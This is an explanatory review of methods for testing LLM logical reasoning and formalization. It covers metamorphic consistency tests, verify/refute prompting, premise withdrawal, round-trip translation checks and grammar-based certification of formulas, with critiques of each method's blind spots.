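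The counts of individual errors are better evidence. For expressions with up to 20 operators (or a tree depth of up to 20 for regular expressions), the judges wrongly accepted non-equivalent pairs at a much higher rate than they rejected equivalent ones. ChatGPT once declared the patterns 100\* and 1(0\*) equivalent. The asterisk in 100\* applies only to the last zero, so the pattern needs at least one zero after the 1, while 1(0\*) also matches a 1 on its own. ChatGPT also treated ¬¬P as equivalent to ¬P and cited the rule of double negation, which makes ¬¬P equivalent to P.

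Two formulas are equivalent when no assignment makes them differ, so answering "equivalent" corresponds to a solver's answer of "unsatisfiable". A model that leans towards "equivalent" is therefore leaning towards "unsatisfiable", but in the 3-SAT experiments most models leaned towards "satisfiable". Tests in a less familiar logic also do not fit the explanation that models simply prefer whichever answer sounds like yes.

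### Correct labels without a solver

*Assessing the (In)Ability of LLMs to Reason in Interval Temporal Logic*, by Bellodi, Casavecchia and colleagues for the TIME 2025 symposium, tests five models on a logic of events that last for some time. Formulas in this logic can express, for example, that if a meeting starts when lunch ends and a call starts when the meeting ends, then the call is later than lunch. Validity in the full logic is undecidable, so no solver can label every formula. The researchers instead started from formulas known to be valid and applied rules that preserve validity, such as replacing every occurrence of a letter with the same formula. Each resulting formula is therefore valid, and its negation is a contradiction, false in every situation.

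Adding only a negation sign would have given the contradictions away, so the authors put two negations in front of each formula that was to stay valid and one in front of each that was to become a contradiction. They then pushed the negations inwards to a random depth. The benchmark has 1,000 valid formulas and 1,000 contradictions, with up to 139 symbols each, and the authors tried nine versions of the prompt.

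Llama 4 Maverick achieved the highest accuracy, 0.82, when given worked examples and told to reason step by step. Most of the models were heavily biased towards answering "invalid". With one of the plainer prompts, DeepSeek V3 recognized every contradiction but only 4% of the valid formulas, for an accuracy of 0.52. Its accuracy rose to 0.75 with a full explanation of the logic, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, so part of the bias came from the prompt.

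The task is easier than it looks. A valid formula is true in every situation and a contradiction is false in every situation, so evaluating a formula in any one situation is enough to tell which it is. No formula in the test is true in some situations and false in others, which is where validity becomes hard. This may be why Llama 4 did about equally well on formulas from fragments of the logic with very different computational complexity. (Bellodi and colleagues suggest another reason, that the formulas in that experiment were short.)

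Labels built this way can also be wrong if a starting formula is wrong. Bellodi and colleagues use whole numbers for times, and one of their example axioms is ⟨B⟩⟨B⟩p ↔ ⟨B⟩p, where ⟨B⟩p means that p holds on some shorter interval with the same start. Suppose p holds only on the interval from 0 to 1. Then ⟨B⟩p is true on the interval from 0 to 2, but ⟨B⟩⟨B⟩p is false there, because p would have to hold on an interval shorter than the one from 0 to 1. The axiom holds when there is always another moment between any two, which is not the case for whole numbers. If the generator used the half that fails, ⟨B⟩p → ⟨B⟩⟨B⟩p, some of the formulas labelled valid are not.

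### Checking the steps as well as the answer

All of these tests grade only the final answer, which a model can reach by bad reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe MATP, a program that also checks the reasoning. They collected 10,830 responses from ten models on 1,083 problems. For each response, GPT-4o translates the premises, the conclusion and every step of the model's reasoning into first-order logic. The theorem prover Vampire then tries to prove each step, and its negation, from the premises. A step counts as true if Vampire proves it, false if Vampire proves its negation, and unknown if Vampire proves neither.

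MATP then collects the true steps and checks whether they are enough to settle the conclusion. This exposes some lucky answers. When GPT-3.5 had to judge the statement "Fiona is not big", it gave the right answer, but its reasoning was that Anne was big, which was true but irrelevant. MATP classifies such a response separately from one with the right answer and sufficient steps.

The authors labelled the steps of 600 responses by hand to test how well the program judged individual steps. The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, for MATP and two language models prompted to do the same job.

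| Problems | MATP | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD (invented categories) | 94 | 48 | 61 |
| ProofWriter (simple facts and rules) | 91 | 49 | 42 |
| FOLIO (written by people) | 84 | 45 | 38 |

GPT-4o did far better when it only translated problems into formal logic and left the inference to a prover. Using MATP, Zheng and colleagues found that general-purpose and reasoning models had similar accuracy on the ProntoQA-OOD problems, but the reasoning models gave sound arguments far more consistently. More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's responses to these problems had only true steps and enough of them to support the answer.

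This is a weaker standard than a proof, however, because MATP checks each step against the premises, not against the steps before it. Under the published algorithm, a response that only stated a correct conclusion would get the top grade, because that one step follows from the premises and is enough to establish the conclusion.

The translations are the other weak point. On FOLIO, 88% of the translated premises were equivalent to the human-written formulas, but a problem has several premises and one bad translation can change the verdict. When Vampire's verdict on the conclusion differs from the answer key, MATP discards the translation and tries again, making up to three attempts in all. It still failed on about 32% of the FOLIO responses, which Zheng and colleagues left out of their comparison of models. The retries also mean that MATP needs an answer key, and that a wrong translation can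 get through if it gives the expected verdict. Zheng and colleagues found that the key was wrong for several FOLIO problems, and on those MATP would reject a correct translation.

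## The case for testing consistency across restatements and withdrawn premises

The round trip and the solved question both need a program to supply a right answer for comparison. Logic can also expose errors when nobody knows the right answer, because it limits which answers can be right together. Programmers have used this idea since the 1990s under the name metamorphic testing. Someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 1.3, but it has to equal the sine of π − 1.3. If the program returns two clearly different numbers, at least one is wrong.

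### Twenty ways to restate a problem

A team at Beihang University applied this idea to language models in a method called Logic-Grounded Metamorphic Testing, and reported the main results in *LGMT* in May 2026. The model must answer each of the two equivalent versions of a problem with "True" if the premises entail the conclusion, "False" if they entail its negation, or "Unknown" if they entail neither.

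The team illustrates the idea with the premises "All birds can fly" and "Tweety is a bird" and the conclusion "Tweety can fly". The law of contraposition allows the tester to replace the first premise with "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". In symbols, the two versions are

∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)) and ∀x (¬Flies(x) → ¬Bird(x)).

The premise "All birds can fly" can be restated as "Anything that can't fly is not a bird". The two are equivalent because each is false exactly when some bird can't fly, so the right answer is "True" either way. With the original premise, a reader can go straight from "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety can fly". With the restatement, the reader has to suppose that Tweety can't fly, see that Tweety would then not be a bird, and reject the supposition. If a model answers "True" to one version and "Unknown" to the other, LGMT records a defect.

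Contraposition is not itself one of LGMT's 20 rules, but the rules reach the same result in smaller steps. They can turn either version into ∀x (¬Bird(x) ∨ Flies(x)) by removing the arrow, cancelling double negations and putting the parts in a fixed order. The rules work at four levels:

| Level | Rules | Example | Average share of pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 10 | Replace p→q with ¬p∨q | 24.8% |
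| Symbol | 2 | Replace "is a social media application" with "has property P" throughout | 33.1% |
| Premises | 5 | Change their order, or repeat one | 16.3% |
| Conclusion | 3 | Add "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |

A program applies a rule to the formula, and a language model then translates the changed statements into English, leaving the others word for word. The team took its problems from three collections that have both English text and formulas, and tested six models on 3,091 pairs. About 86% of the pairs came from FOLIO. One of the 20 rules, which removes trivially true or false parts of a formula, applied to none of the problems.

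The team also knew the right answers, although the test itself doesn't use them, so it could sort the pairs in more detail. These are the results when the prompt told the models to reason step by step:

| Model | Right both times | Same wrong answer twice | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 18.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8% | 16.4% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 56.7% | 13.9% | 29.4% |
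| o4-mini | 56.2% | 21.7% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 55.7% | 19.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.4% | 22.2% | 25.4% |

A tester without an answer key can see only the last column. It covers between half (o4-mini) and two thirds (DeepSeek Reasoner) of the pairs in which the model made at least one error. It also ranks the models misleadingly, because DeepSeek Reasoner contradicted itself most often but was right both times about as often as GPT-5.2.

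The team concludes that many right answers on ordinary benchmarks are luck. Luck could explain why an answer changed, but so could difficulty, because the restated problems were harder. GPT-5.2 was right on 73% of the original versions and on at most 67% of the restated ones. One restated premise begins "For every application, either it is not a social media application, or...", which many people would have to read twice. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the milder rewrites. Repeating a premise that was already in the problem changed 15.9% of answers, and adding an irrelevant one changed 14.8%.

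Changing the prompt helped only some of the models. Without worked examples, telling a model to reason step by step raised the share of changed answers for five of the six and left o4-mini's unchanged. With both worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's share fell to 18.6% and Claude's to 17.2%, but DeepSeek Chat's rose to 26.0%.

### When the changed answer is correct

A changed answer is evidence of an error only if the two English versions mean the same thing. The LGMT tool helps with part of this. According to the October 2026 paper, also called *LGMT*, when a user adds a rewriting rule, Z3 checks that it preserves meaning on five sample problems. This will expose a badly wrong rule, but it can't prove that a rule is right.

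Z3 checks only formulas, so the team audited the English separately. It drew 360 of the 4,613 recorded defects at random and had GPT-5.4 look for restatements that did not match their formulas. People checked the 54 that GPT-5.4 flagged and found four changes of meaning and one case where the software had misread the model's answer. That is a false-alarm rate of 1.4% across the 360. Nobody checked the other 306 by hand, so the true rate could be higher.

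The audit also compared each restatement only with its own formula, so it could not catch a problem whose original English and formula had never matched. One of the team's own examples seems to have this flaw. Its premises include that a text summarization model "is trained with machine learning algorithms", and its conclusion is that the summarization model is trained with supervised learning. The tested model answered "True", as expected. When LGMT replaced the predicates with abstract names such as Pre1 and Pre5, the tested model switched to "Unknown". The team presents this as a failure to follow logical structure.

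In the formula, however, the premise about training has become "for every x, if the summarization model is trained with x, then x is a machine learning algorithm." This premise doesn't require the model to be trained with anything. The other four premises also have the form "for every x, if...", while the conclusion requires that some x exists. In a world where the summarization model has no training method, every premise is true and the conclusion is false. So "unknown" is the right answer to the restated problem, and the tested model gave the right reason, that the premises don't guarantee that such an x exists.

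When LGMT renames a predicate, it has to generate new English for every statement that contains it, which exposes hidden mismatches between the original English and its formulas. Reordering the premises keeps the original wording. This may partly explain why renaming changed about twice as many answers as reordering (34.0% against 14.8%), though nobody has counted the mismatches. A fairer comparison would generate the English for both versions from their formulas.

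The most damaging rewrite, which adds a false alternative to the conclusion, such as "or five times five equals one", has a similar problem. It changed 37.5% of answers on average and 53% of DeepSeek Reasoner's. If the original answer was "True", it should stay "True". But if it was "False", the premises rule out the original conclusion and contain nothing about arithmetic, so "Unknown" is a defensible answer for a model that relies strictly on the premises.

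### Asking a model to verify and to refute

A tester can also look for contradictions about a single statement without restating it. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) use what they call bilateral evaluation, in which one prompt asks the model whether it can verify a statement and a separate prompt asks whether it can refute it. Given the statement that America was discovered in 1492, their example model would not verify the date because people had reached America much earlier, and would not refute it because the date is right from the point of view of European exploration.

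They tested six models from the generation of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 4 on factual claims, half of them true. This is how the answers divided on 400 claims from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| The model's answers | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies the claim and can't refute it | 23% | 23% |
| Refutes the claim and can't verify it | 36% | 27% |
| Both verifies and refutes it | 31% | 30% |
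| Can do neither | 11% | 20% |

The models' answers give exactly one truth value, true or false, to only 50 to 60% of the claims, so they do not form a classical assignment, which gives every claim exactly one. A model that gives a claim neither value may lack the relevant knowledge, which is not a fault, but if it gives the claim both values, at least one of its answers is wrong.

The results varied widely between developers. With a step-by-step prompt, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the claims and almost always did at least one. The Claude models did both for 20% of the claims and neither for 30%. The share of contradictions also varied with the wording of the prompt, averaging about 44% across the three model families with the step-by-step prompt and about 30% over all the prompts.

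Contradictory answers from a model are a problem for any program that reasons from them. No situation makes p∧¬p true, so in classical logic it entails every statement. Allen and colleagues therefore pass the answers to a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction about one statement does not entail all the others. They applied it to 940 statements about the safety of medicines and found 92 contradictions. In one of these, the model could refute a derived claim that certain opioids are not addictive.

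They also use the method to decide when a model should abstain. If a program accepts a verdict only when the model does exactly one of the two things, the larger models' F1 score on SimpleQA rises from 0.66 to 0.74. But the program then gives no verdict on about 42% of the claims, while the 0.66 score covers all of them, so some of the gain may come from skipping harder claims.

Several answers can also clash without any two of them contradicting each other. Suppose a model's answers are p, q and "not both p and q". Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tests for such clashes by asking a model five to eight related questions about one set of premises and using a solver to check whether the answers can all be true at once. When the solver found a clash, it identified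 the conflicting answers and the model revised them. This raised the share of consistent sets from 56% to 94%. A consistent set can still be wrong, because it only has to fit one possible situation. For example, a model could claim that a statement follows from the premises when they merely allow it.

### Withdrawing a premise

The premises stay fixed in all of these tests. Classical truth maintenance systems handled changing premises, and in November 2026 Park and colleagues tested whether language models can do the same in conversation. The model first answers a question from some evidence. The tester then withdraws part of that evidence and asks again, with the earlier conversation still in the model's context.

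The simplest task is to choose among three candidates. The right choice is the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The right answer is B. If the tester withdraws B's priority, the answer is still B, but now because of the score. In a companion case, B has priority but another candidate has the highest score, so withdrawing B's priority changes the answer.

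The other tasks use bAbI's short stories about where people are, FOLIO, and the facts and rules of ProofWriter. A program computed the expected answers for all four tasks by applying the selection rule to the candidates, following the remaining reports in the stories, running a solver on FOLIO's formulas, and drawing every possible inference in ProofWriter. The expected answers therefore come from logic or fixed rules rather than people's opinions about each withdrawal. FOLIO still relies partly on annotation, because people wrote its formulas and the researchers kept only problems on which the solver agreed with the published label.

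The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The brackets show results when the model briefly explained its reasoning before the second answer.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | After it, when the answer should stay | After it, when the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 (74.5) | 93.1 (91.8) |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 (79.8) | 56.4 (80.1) |
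| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 (53.5) | 81.3 (80.9) |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 (41.2) | 42.3 (58.4) |

The candidate task gives the clearest evidence, because every model got the first question right. After a candidate's priority was withdrawn, the models abandoned their correct answer more than half the time, although keeping it only required finding the largest of three numbers. Their written explanations suggest this happened partly because some models took the candidate to be withdrawn too, and then chose the better of the other two.

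On FOLIO, when withdrawing a premise should change the answer, the new answer is always "Unknown". A model that said "Unknown" after every withdrawal would score 100% on those cases and zero on the ones where the answer should stay the same, and average scores are also higher on the first kind. Like matched pairs of formulas, the two kinds of case are informative only together. Park and colleagues point out that two earlier tests, ReviseQA and DeltaLogic, removed support only where the answer then had to change, so a model could have done well on those cases by always giving up its conclusion. The 500 FOLIO test cases provide less evidence than 500 independent problems would, because the researchers made them from only 24 original problems by renaming things, reordering premises and negating conclusions.

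Telling the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average in cases where the answer should stay the same. Training five models on examples of a task raised their scores on that task's cases by 32 to 53 points on average. But training on the candidate task raised scores on the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points, so the models seem to have learned mostly how to do that task. The largest of the ten models has 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models available by late 2026.

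### Keeping the reasons outside the model

If models are bad at tracking what a conclusion depends on, a separate program could do it for them, as Doyle's did. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their program as a truth maintenance system for the memory of AI agents. These agents store notes in ordinary language and consult them later. Suppose an agent has noted that a user lives in Sydney and has recommended restaurants on that basis. When the user moves to San Francisco, PACMI marks the old address as superseded and follows the recorded links to the notes that depend on it. It marks these as needing verification or as useful only for questions about the past. It deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer questions such as "Where did the user live before?"

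PACMI made 3 errors on 300 test questions, while the best competing method made 29. Most of the difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact, which PACMI checks for with an extra call to a language model. The part that resembles a truth maintenance system contributed less. When Wang and colleagues stopped PACMI from following the links, it made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The benchmark also supplied the links ready-made, and extracting them from an agent's raw notes remains unsolved.

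PACMI does not solve the difficulty Park and colleagues found, either. Under its published rules, a note becomes inactive as soon as one of its supports fails, even if another support still stands. Doyle's system would have kept the belief. The benchmark could not test this case because each dependent note in it has only one support.

### The model that always answers "Unknown"

A model that answered "Unknown" to every question would get a perfect score on LGMT's test. It would also pass the test of Salla and colleagues, because "Unknown" doesn't contradict any other answer. They therefore report how often models gave that answer. The share stayed between 17% and 19% with and without the solver's help, so the models did not become more consistent by abstaining more.

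Adding more logical relations would not be enough to catch a model that always answers "Unknown". If the tester negates the conclusion, for example, "True" should become "False" and "False" should become "True", so a model that always answers "True" fails. But "Unknown" should stay "Unknown", so a model that always gives that answer passes.

In real models too, consistency scores can hide a large difference in accuracy. DeepSeek Reasoner changed its answer between the two versions of a problem in 20.7% of LGMT's pairs with the plainest prompt, and in 20.5% with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. But it got both versions right 50% of the time with the plainest prompt and 70% of the time with the other. The gain came mostly from consistent wrong answers becoming consistent right ones.

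Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found the same thing outside formal logic. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, mostly from professional exams, and varied each question in up to ten ways. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and in more than three quarters of those the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Comparing the two models did not solve the problem, because they shared 3.5 times as many consistent errors as chance would predict.

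Consistency was still informative, since about 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. A tester needs to know the error rate among consistent answers before trusting them, and rephrasing the questions cannot reveal it. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring it on a small labelled sample. A solver can often supply the labels for problems that already have accurate formulas. People have to label the answers to questions like those about finance, but they don't need to label many. If the true rate is 6%, checking 200 randomly chosen consistent answers will usually give an estimate within about three percentage points.

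## Does a passed round trip show that the meaning was kept?

When a round trip fails, at least one translation was wrong. A round trip can also pass when both translations were wrong, because two mistakes can cancel. Karia and colleagues write that when a logical formula passes, the English in the middle is an equivalent translation of it, but they also call cases where mistakes cancel false positives and give a formula for how often to expect them.

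### The chance that two mistakes cancel

The formula is

(1 − p_I)(1 − p_A) p_H

- p_I is the probability that the model describes the starting formula correctly in English.
- p_A is the probability that it translates a description correctly back into a formula.
- p_H is the probability that, when both translations are wrong, the final formula happens to be equivalent to the first.

Suppose p_I and p_A are both 0.8 and p_H is 0.1. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004, so 0.4% of all round trips are false positives. The model gets both translations right 64% of the time, so 64.4% of formulas pass, and only about one pass in 160 is a false positive.

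The paper defines p_H slightly differently, as the probability of returning to an equivalent formula given only that the English is wrong. If the model gets back to an equivalent formula from wrong English, it must have mistranslated that English, so this p_H already includes the second mistake, and multiplying by (1 − p_A) counts it twice. With the same numbers, the correct rate would be 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. The definition in the list above avoids this problem, as long as p_A is the model's success rate on wrong descriptions specifically.

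Undeserved passes also make up a larger share of the total when the model is bad at translating. If p_I and p_A drop to 0.3 and p_H stays at 0.1, the model gets both translations right 9% of the time and has false positives 4.9% of the time. More than a third of its passes are then undeserved. (For long formulas p_H would probably be much lower than 0.1, because there are so many more ways to be wrong.)

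### One model makes both translations

Karia and colleagues expect p_H to approach zero as models improve. If mistakes were random, p_H would already be tiny for formulas with many letters. But the same model writes the English and reads it, so it may make matching mistakes. A model that habitually confuses "not both" with "neither" might describe ¬p∧¬q as "not both p and q" and then translate that back to ¬p∧¬q. This is the reverse of the earlier example about rain and wind, and the checker would again record a pass. Clearing the model's context between the two translations doesn't help, because the habit doesn't depend on the context.

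Real models have made the first of these mistakes. In one of Karia and colleagues' examples, a model described ¬p11∧¬p8 as "p11 and p8 are not both true". It then translated its own sentence correctly, as ¬(p11∧p8), and the checker caught the error. GPT-4o often described the asterisk in a regular expression as "one or more", although it means "zero or more". In the published example, the model described 1\*0 this way and then correctly translated the wrong description into (1\*)10, so the round trip failed. If the model had also written 1\* for "one or more", the pattern would have come back unchanged and passed.

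So the two mistakes don't always occur together. The examples can't show how often they do, because they come from a list of errors that the test caught.

Correlated errors could produce many more false positives. Suppose again that a model describes 20% of formulas wrongly, but that it misreads nine in ten of those descriptions in the way that restores the original formula. False positives then make up 18% of all round trips instead of 0.4%. In the extreme case, a model that swapped "and" with "or" whenever it wrote or read English would pass every test while getting most of its English wrong. A model trained on ordinary English is very unlikely to do that, but a narrower consistent error, like the one with "not both", is plausible.

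Karia and colleagues cite the correlation between AutoEval scores and other benchmarks as evidence that false positives are rare. This is fairly weak evidence, because the scores could still rank models correctly even if every model had a few percent of false positives.

Researchers in machine translation ran into the same problem long ago. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated manuals for farm machinery, cites early work in which the idiom "tit for tat" was translated badly, yet translating it back restored the original exactly. A program that translates an idiom word by word can produce nonsense and then turn it back into the original words. The paper also cites a study of 52 people who used machine translation. Seeing a back-translation made them more confident but did not improve their translations.

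Using a different model for the second translation would expose habits that only one of the models has, but not mistakes that both make.

### Whether more rounds help

Karia and colleagues argue that false positives become less likely with more rounds, because the probability for n rounds is the one-round probability raised to the power n. With the numbers above, the probability for two rounds is 0.004², or 0.0016%.

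But that is the probability that *every* round contains a pair of cancelling mistakes. Judging whether the meaning survived requires the probability that *at least one* round does, which grows with each added round. The table assumes that the rounds are independent, with p_I and p_A at 0.8 and p_H at 0.1.

| Rounds | Every round is a false positive | Series that pass every round | Passing series with at least one false positive |
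|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 64.4% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.0016% | 41.5% | 1.2% |
| 5 | practically 0 | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 1.2% | 6.0% |

Few series last ten rounds, but those that do are about ten times as likely to contain a wrong description as those that last one round. This doesn't affect AutoEval's published scores, which use a single round.

More rounds also don't re-examine the first description, because the model writes new English each time. A tester who doubts a description would do better to have the model translate it several times. That would probably expose mistakes that cancelled by luck, but not mistakes that cancelled because of a habit of the model's. Asking the same model again can't expose what *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a "self-consistent error", a wrong answer that a model repeats, in equivalent words, in all of fifteen further samples.

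### Starting from English: the Texas statutes

In AutoEval, a false positive takes two mistakes. If the round trip starts from English, one can be enough.

Amrollahi and colleagues start from Texas statutes and compare the formulas produced by the first and third translations. An invented rule shows how an error can pass this test: "A driver must stop behind a school bus if the bus has stopped and its lights are flashing." If the first translation leaves out the lights, the formula requires drivers to stop behind every stopped school bus. The model then correctly translates this formula as "A driver must stop behind a school bus if the bus has stopped", and correctly translates that sentence into a second formula. The rule passes because the two formulas are equivalent, even though both formulas misstate the rule.

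Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't detect an omission that both formulas share, because the final comparison doesn't include the original rule. AutoEval compares the final formula with the starting formula, so if the English leaves out a condition that matters, the round trip fails unless the model puts the condition back by mistake.

The Texas study, from April 2026, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules. Both models had to use a fixed vocabulary for each area of law. When the two formulas were not equivalent, the model had up to three attempts to identify the first translation that lost meaning and redo it and everything after it.

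As a second check on meaning, the researchers used a much smaller language model that estimates whether one text follows from another. They ran it on each original rule and its back-translation, and counted the rule as having drifted if the model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated.

| Rules and model | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair | Drift among rules that passed | Drift among rules that failed |
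|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Rules that failed drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. Across all the repair methods tested, about 16% of passing rules drifted, compared with 29% of failing ones. The gap also existed before any repair (15% against 24%), so it doesn't arise only because repair leaves the hardest rules unsolved.

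A pass is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that the formula is faithful. Most of the failing rules didn't drift either. One likely reason is that a rule can fail because of the last translation, which doesn't affect the back-translation or the first formula. Claude attributed more than half of its failures to that step.

Repair also improved agreement much more than it reduced drift in meaning. Across the four rows, the number of passing rules rose from 258 to 378 out of 453, but the number that drifted fell only from 86 to 80. This can happen because correcting only the last translation can make a rule pass without changing the formula that states the law.

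The drift figures are noisy, because the small model tends to rely on shared words and legal back-translations are wordy. One author therefore compared 25 of Claude's first formulas with the original rules, without seeing which had passed. Thirteen of the 14 that passed were faithful, as were eight of the 11 that failed, and the other four had only minor faults. This suggests that the drift figures may exaggerate the problem. But a gap at least this large in favour of the formulas that passed would arise by chance about one time in five, and although none of those 14 had a serious error, the true rate of serious errors among formulas that pass could still be nearly 20%.

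### Sentences with more than one meaning

So far each sentence has had one right translation, but many English sentences have several. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use the example "Every student read a book". It could mean either of these:

∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))

∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

The first formula is true if each student read at least one book. The second is true only if all of them read the same book. If the only students are Ana, who read only *Emma*, and Ben, who read only *Dracula*, the first formula is true and the second is false. Clark and Katz cite an audit of datasets that pair sentences with formulas, in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate reading.

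Suppose a round trip starts from the formula for "There is one book that every student read", and the model describes it as "Every student read a book". Many people would take that sentence to mean that the students may have read different books. The model still passes if it translates the sentence back into the original formula, and it fails if it chooses the formula for the other reading, even though its translations into English and back are each defensible on their own.

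It is fair to count that as a failure in AutoEval, because the model is told to write a description from which the formula can be rebuilt, and it could have written "There is one book that every student read". But a model that formalizes a statute or a contract can't choose the wording, so it may have to guess what the author meant.

Newer models handle this kind of sentence well when they translate between human languages. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of such round trips, reports near-perfect scores for current frontier models on the scope of words like "every". But the other language may allow the same two readings, so the model can leave the sentence ambiguous, whereas it has to choose one reading when it writes a formula.

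Two formal statements can also differ in ways that their English descriptions don't show. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, give an example from Java. The specification was that after an item is inserted into a list at a valid position, the value at that position is the inserted item. One of the model's formal versions crashed if the item was null, Java's empty value. A language model described this version in English as requiring that the element at that position "equals the inserted element", and the model that compared the description with the specification gave it a perfect score. The description didn't show the fault, which was in how the formal version checked equality.

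Liu and colleagues found the fault by running the code on test inputs. Their program, Monty, can show the programmer a case where two formal versions disagree, here the insertion of null, and ask which result is right. In their experiments, an answer key stood in for the programmer. With a fairly small model, the share of Monty's answers that were correct rose from 75% to 91.6% on one set of problems.

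### A reference from outside the model

The sceptics' position is that a model's agreement with itself can't establish what a sentence means, so the reference has to come from somewhere else. Clark and Katz take theirs from the English Resource Grammar, a large set of grammatical rules that people wrote by hand. Their program, FOL-Proof, checks a model's translation of a sentence as follows:

1. A parser uses the grammar to find the possible structures of the sentence.
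2. Another program works out the possible scopes of words like "every", "a" and "not" in each structure.
3. Fixed rules convert each result into a formula.
4. Z3 compares the model's formula with each of these.

The program gives one of four verdicts, without using a language model. It certifies a formula if it is equivalent to at least one reading of the sentence. It reports that a formula is not derivable if the search was complete and no supported reading matches. It abstains if the search was incomplete, the grammar or conversion rules don't cover the sentence, or the solver gives no answer. Malformed formulas get a separate verdict. For "Every student read a book", a complete search would certify either of the two formulas above.

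Clark and Katz tested the program on correct formulas and on copies altered in one place, for instance by adding a negation or reversing who did what to whom. They also built three alternative checks with Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct formulas that the check accepted, then the share of altered formulas that it rejected.

| Check | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
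|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Formula to English to formula | 90% / 22% | 93% / 17% | 5% / 96% |
| Back-translation compared with the original sentence | 53% / 86% | 98% / 98% | 59% / 68% |
| Model shown the sentence and the formula | 80% / 98% | 95% / 98% | 99% / 50% |

The second row is an adaptation of AutoEval's round trip, and it rejected only 22% of the altered ProofWriter formulas. This version of the test doesn't use the original sentence. Suppose that sentence is "The cat chases the dog" and the altered formula is Chases(Dog, Cat). A good translator turns the formula into "The dog chases the cat" and back into Chases(Dog, Cat), so the formula passes. With a perfect translator, every formula would pass, right or wrong, so the 22% mostly reflects Qwen's translation errors.

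LongFaithCheck, which Clark and Katz wrote themselves, has longer sentences with seven to ten predicates. On these sentences, Qwen could rarely recover the formula it started from, so the round trip rejected nearly everything, including 95% of the correct formulas.

The method in the third row of the table, adapted from Liu and colleagues, also uses a back-translation but compares it with the original sentence. On PrOntoQA, this raised the rejection rate from 17% to 98% with the same model. The results on the other two collections were much weaker.

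FOL-Proof's perfect scores also need qualification, because they come from collections of simple, regular English, and the conversion rules include conventions for particular collections. The rules don't cover words such as "might" and "must", most relative clauses, or pronouns that refer to earlier sentences. When Clark and Katz ran the program on all the correct ProofWriter formulas, it accepted 78% and abstained on the rest. The ProofWriter column leaves out cases where it abstained.

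Abstentions are more likely to block a problem that has many sentences, since one uncertified premise is enough to block it. When a reasoning program used only certified formulas, every answer it gave was right, but it answered only 26% of ProofWriter questions. When it used the first formula that would run, certified or not, it answered 90% of the questions and got 85% of those right.

A certificate also shows only that the formula is one possible meaning of the sentence, not that it is the intended one. On PrOntoQA, FOL-Proof certified 42 translations that disagreed with the answer key, all for sentences of the form "As are not B". The grammar allows "Cats are not reptiles" to mean that not all cats are reptiles, a reading hardly anyone would intend.

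### Using the original requirement

An English text is itself an outside reference for checking its formalization, but it is difficult to compare with a formula. A direct approach is to show a model both and ask whether they have the same meaning, but after seeing the text, the model may interpret the formula as matching it even when it doesn't.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to describe the formal statement in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model to compare that description with the requirement. For example, if the requirement is to sort a list, the formal statement might require only that the output be in order and omit the condition that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would then satisfy the statement. A model that hasn't read the word "sort" is less likely to add the missing condition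 to its description.

They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four formal languages. Their score averages the share of correct statements accepted and the share of wrong statements rejected. The two-step method beat a single model that saw both texts by 8.2 to 9.8 points, and by 4.2 to 6.0 points when the single model got the same list of hints. When the requirement was no longer hidden from the first model, the share of wrong statements the method caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points.

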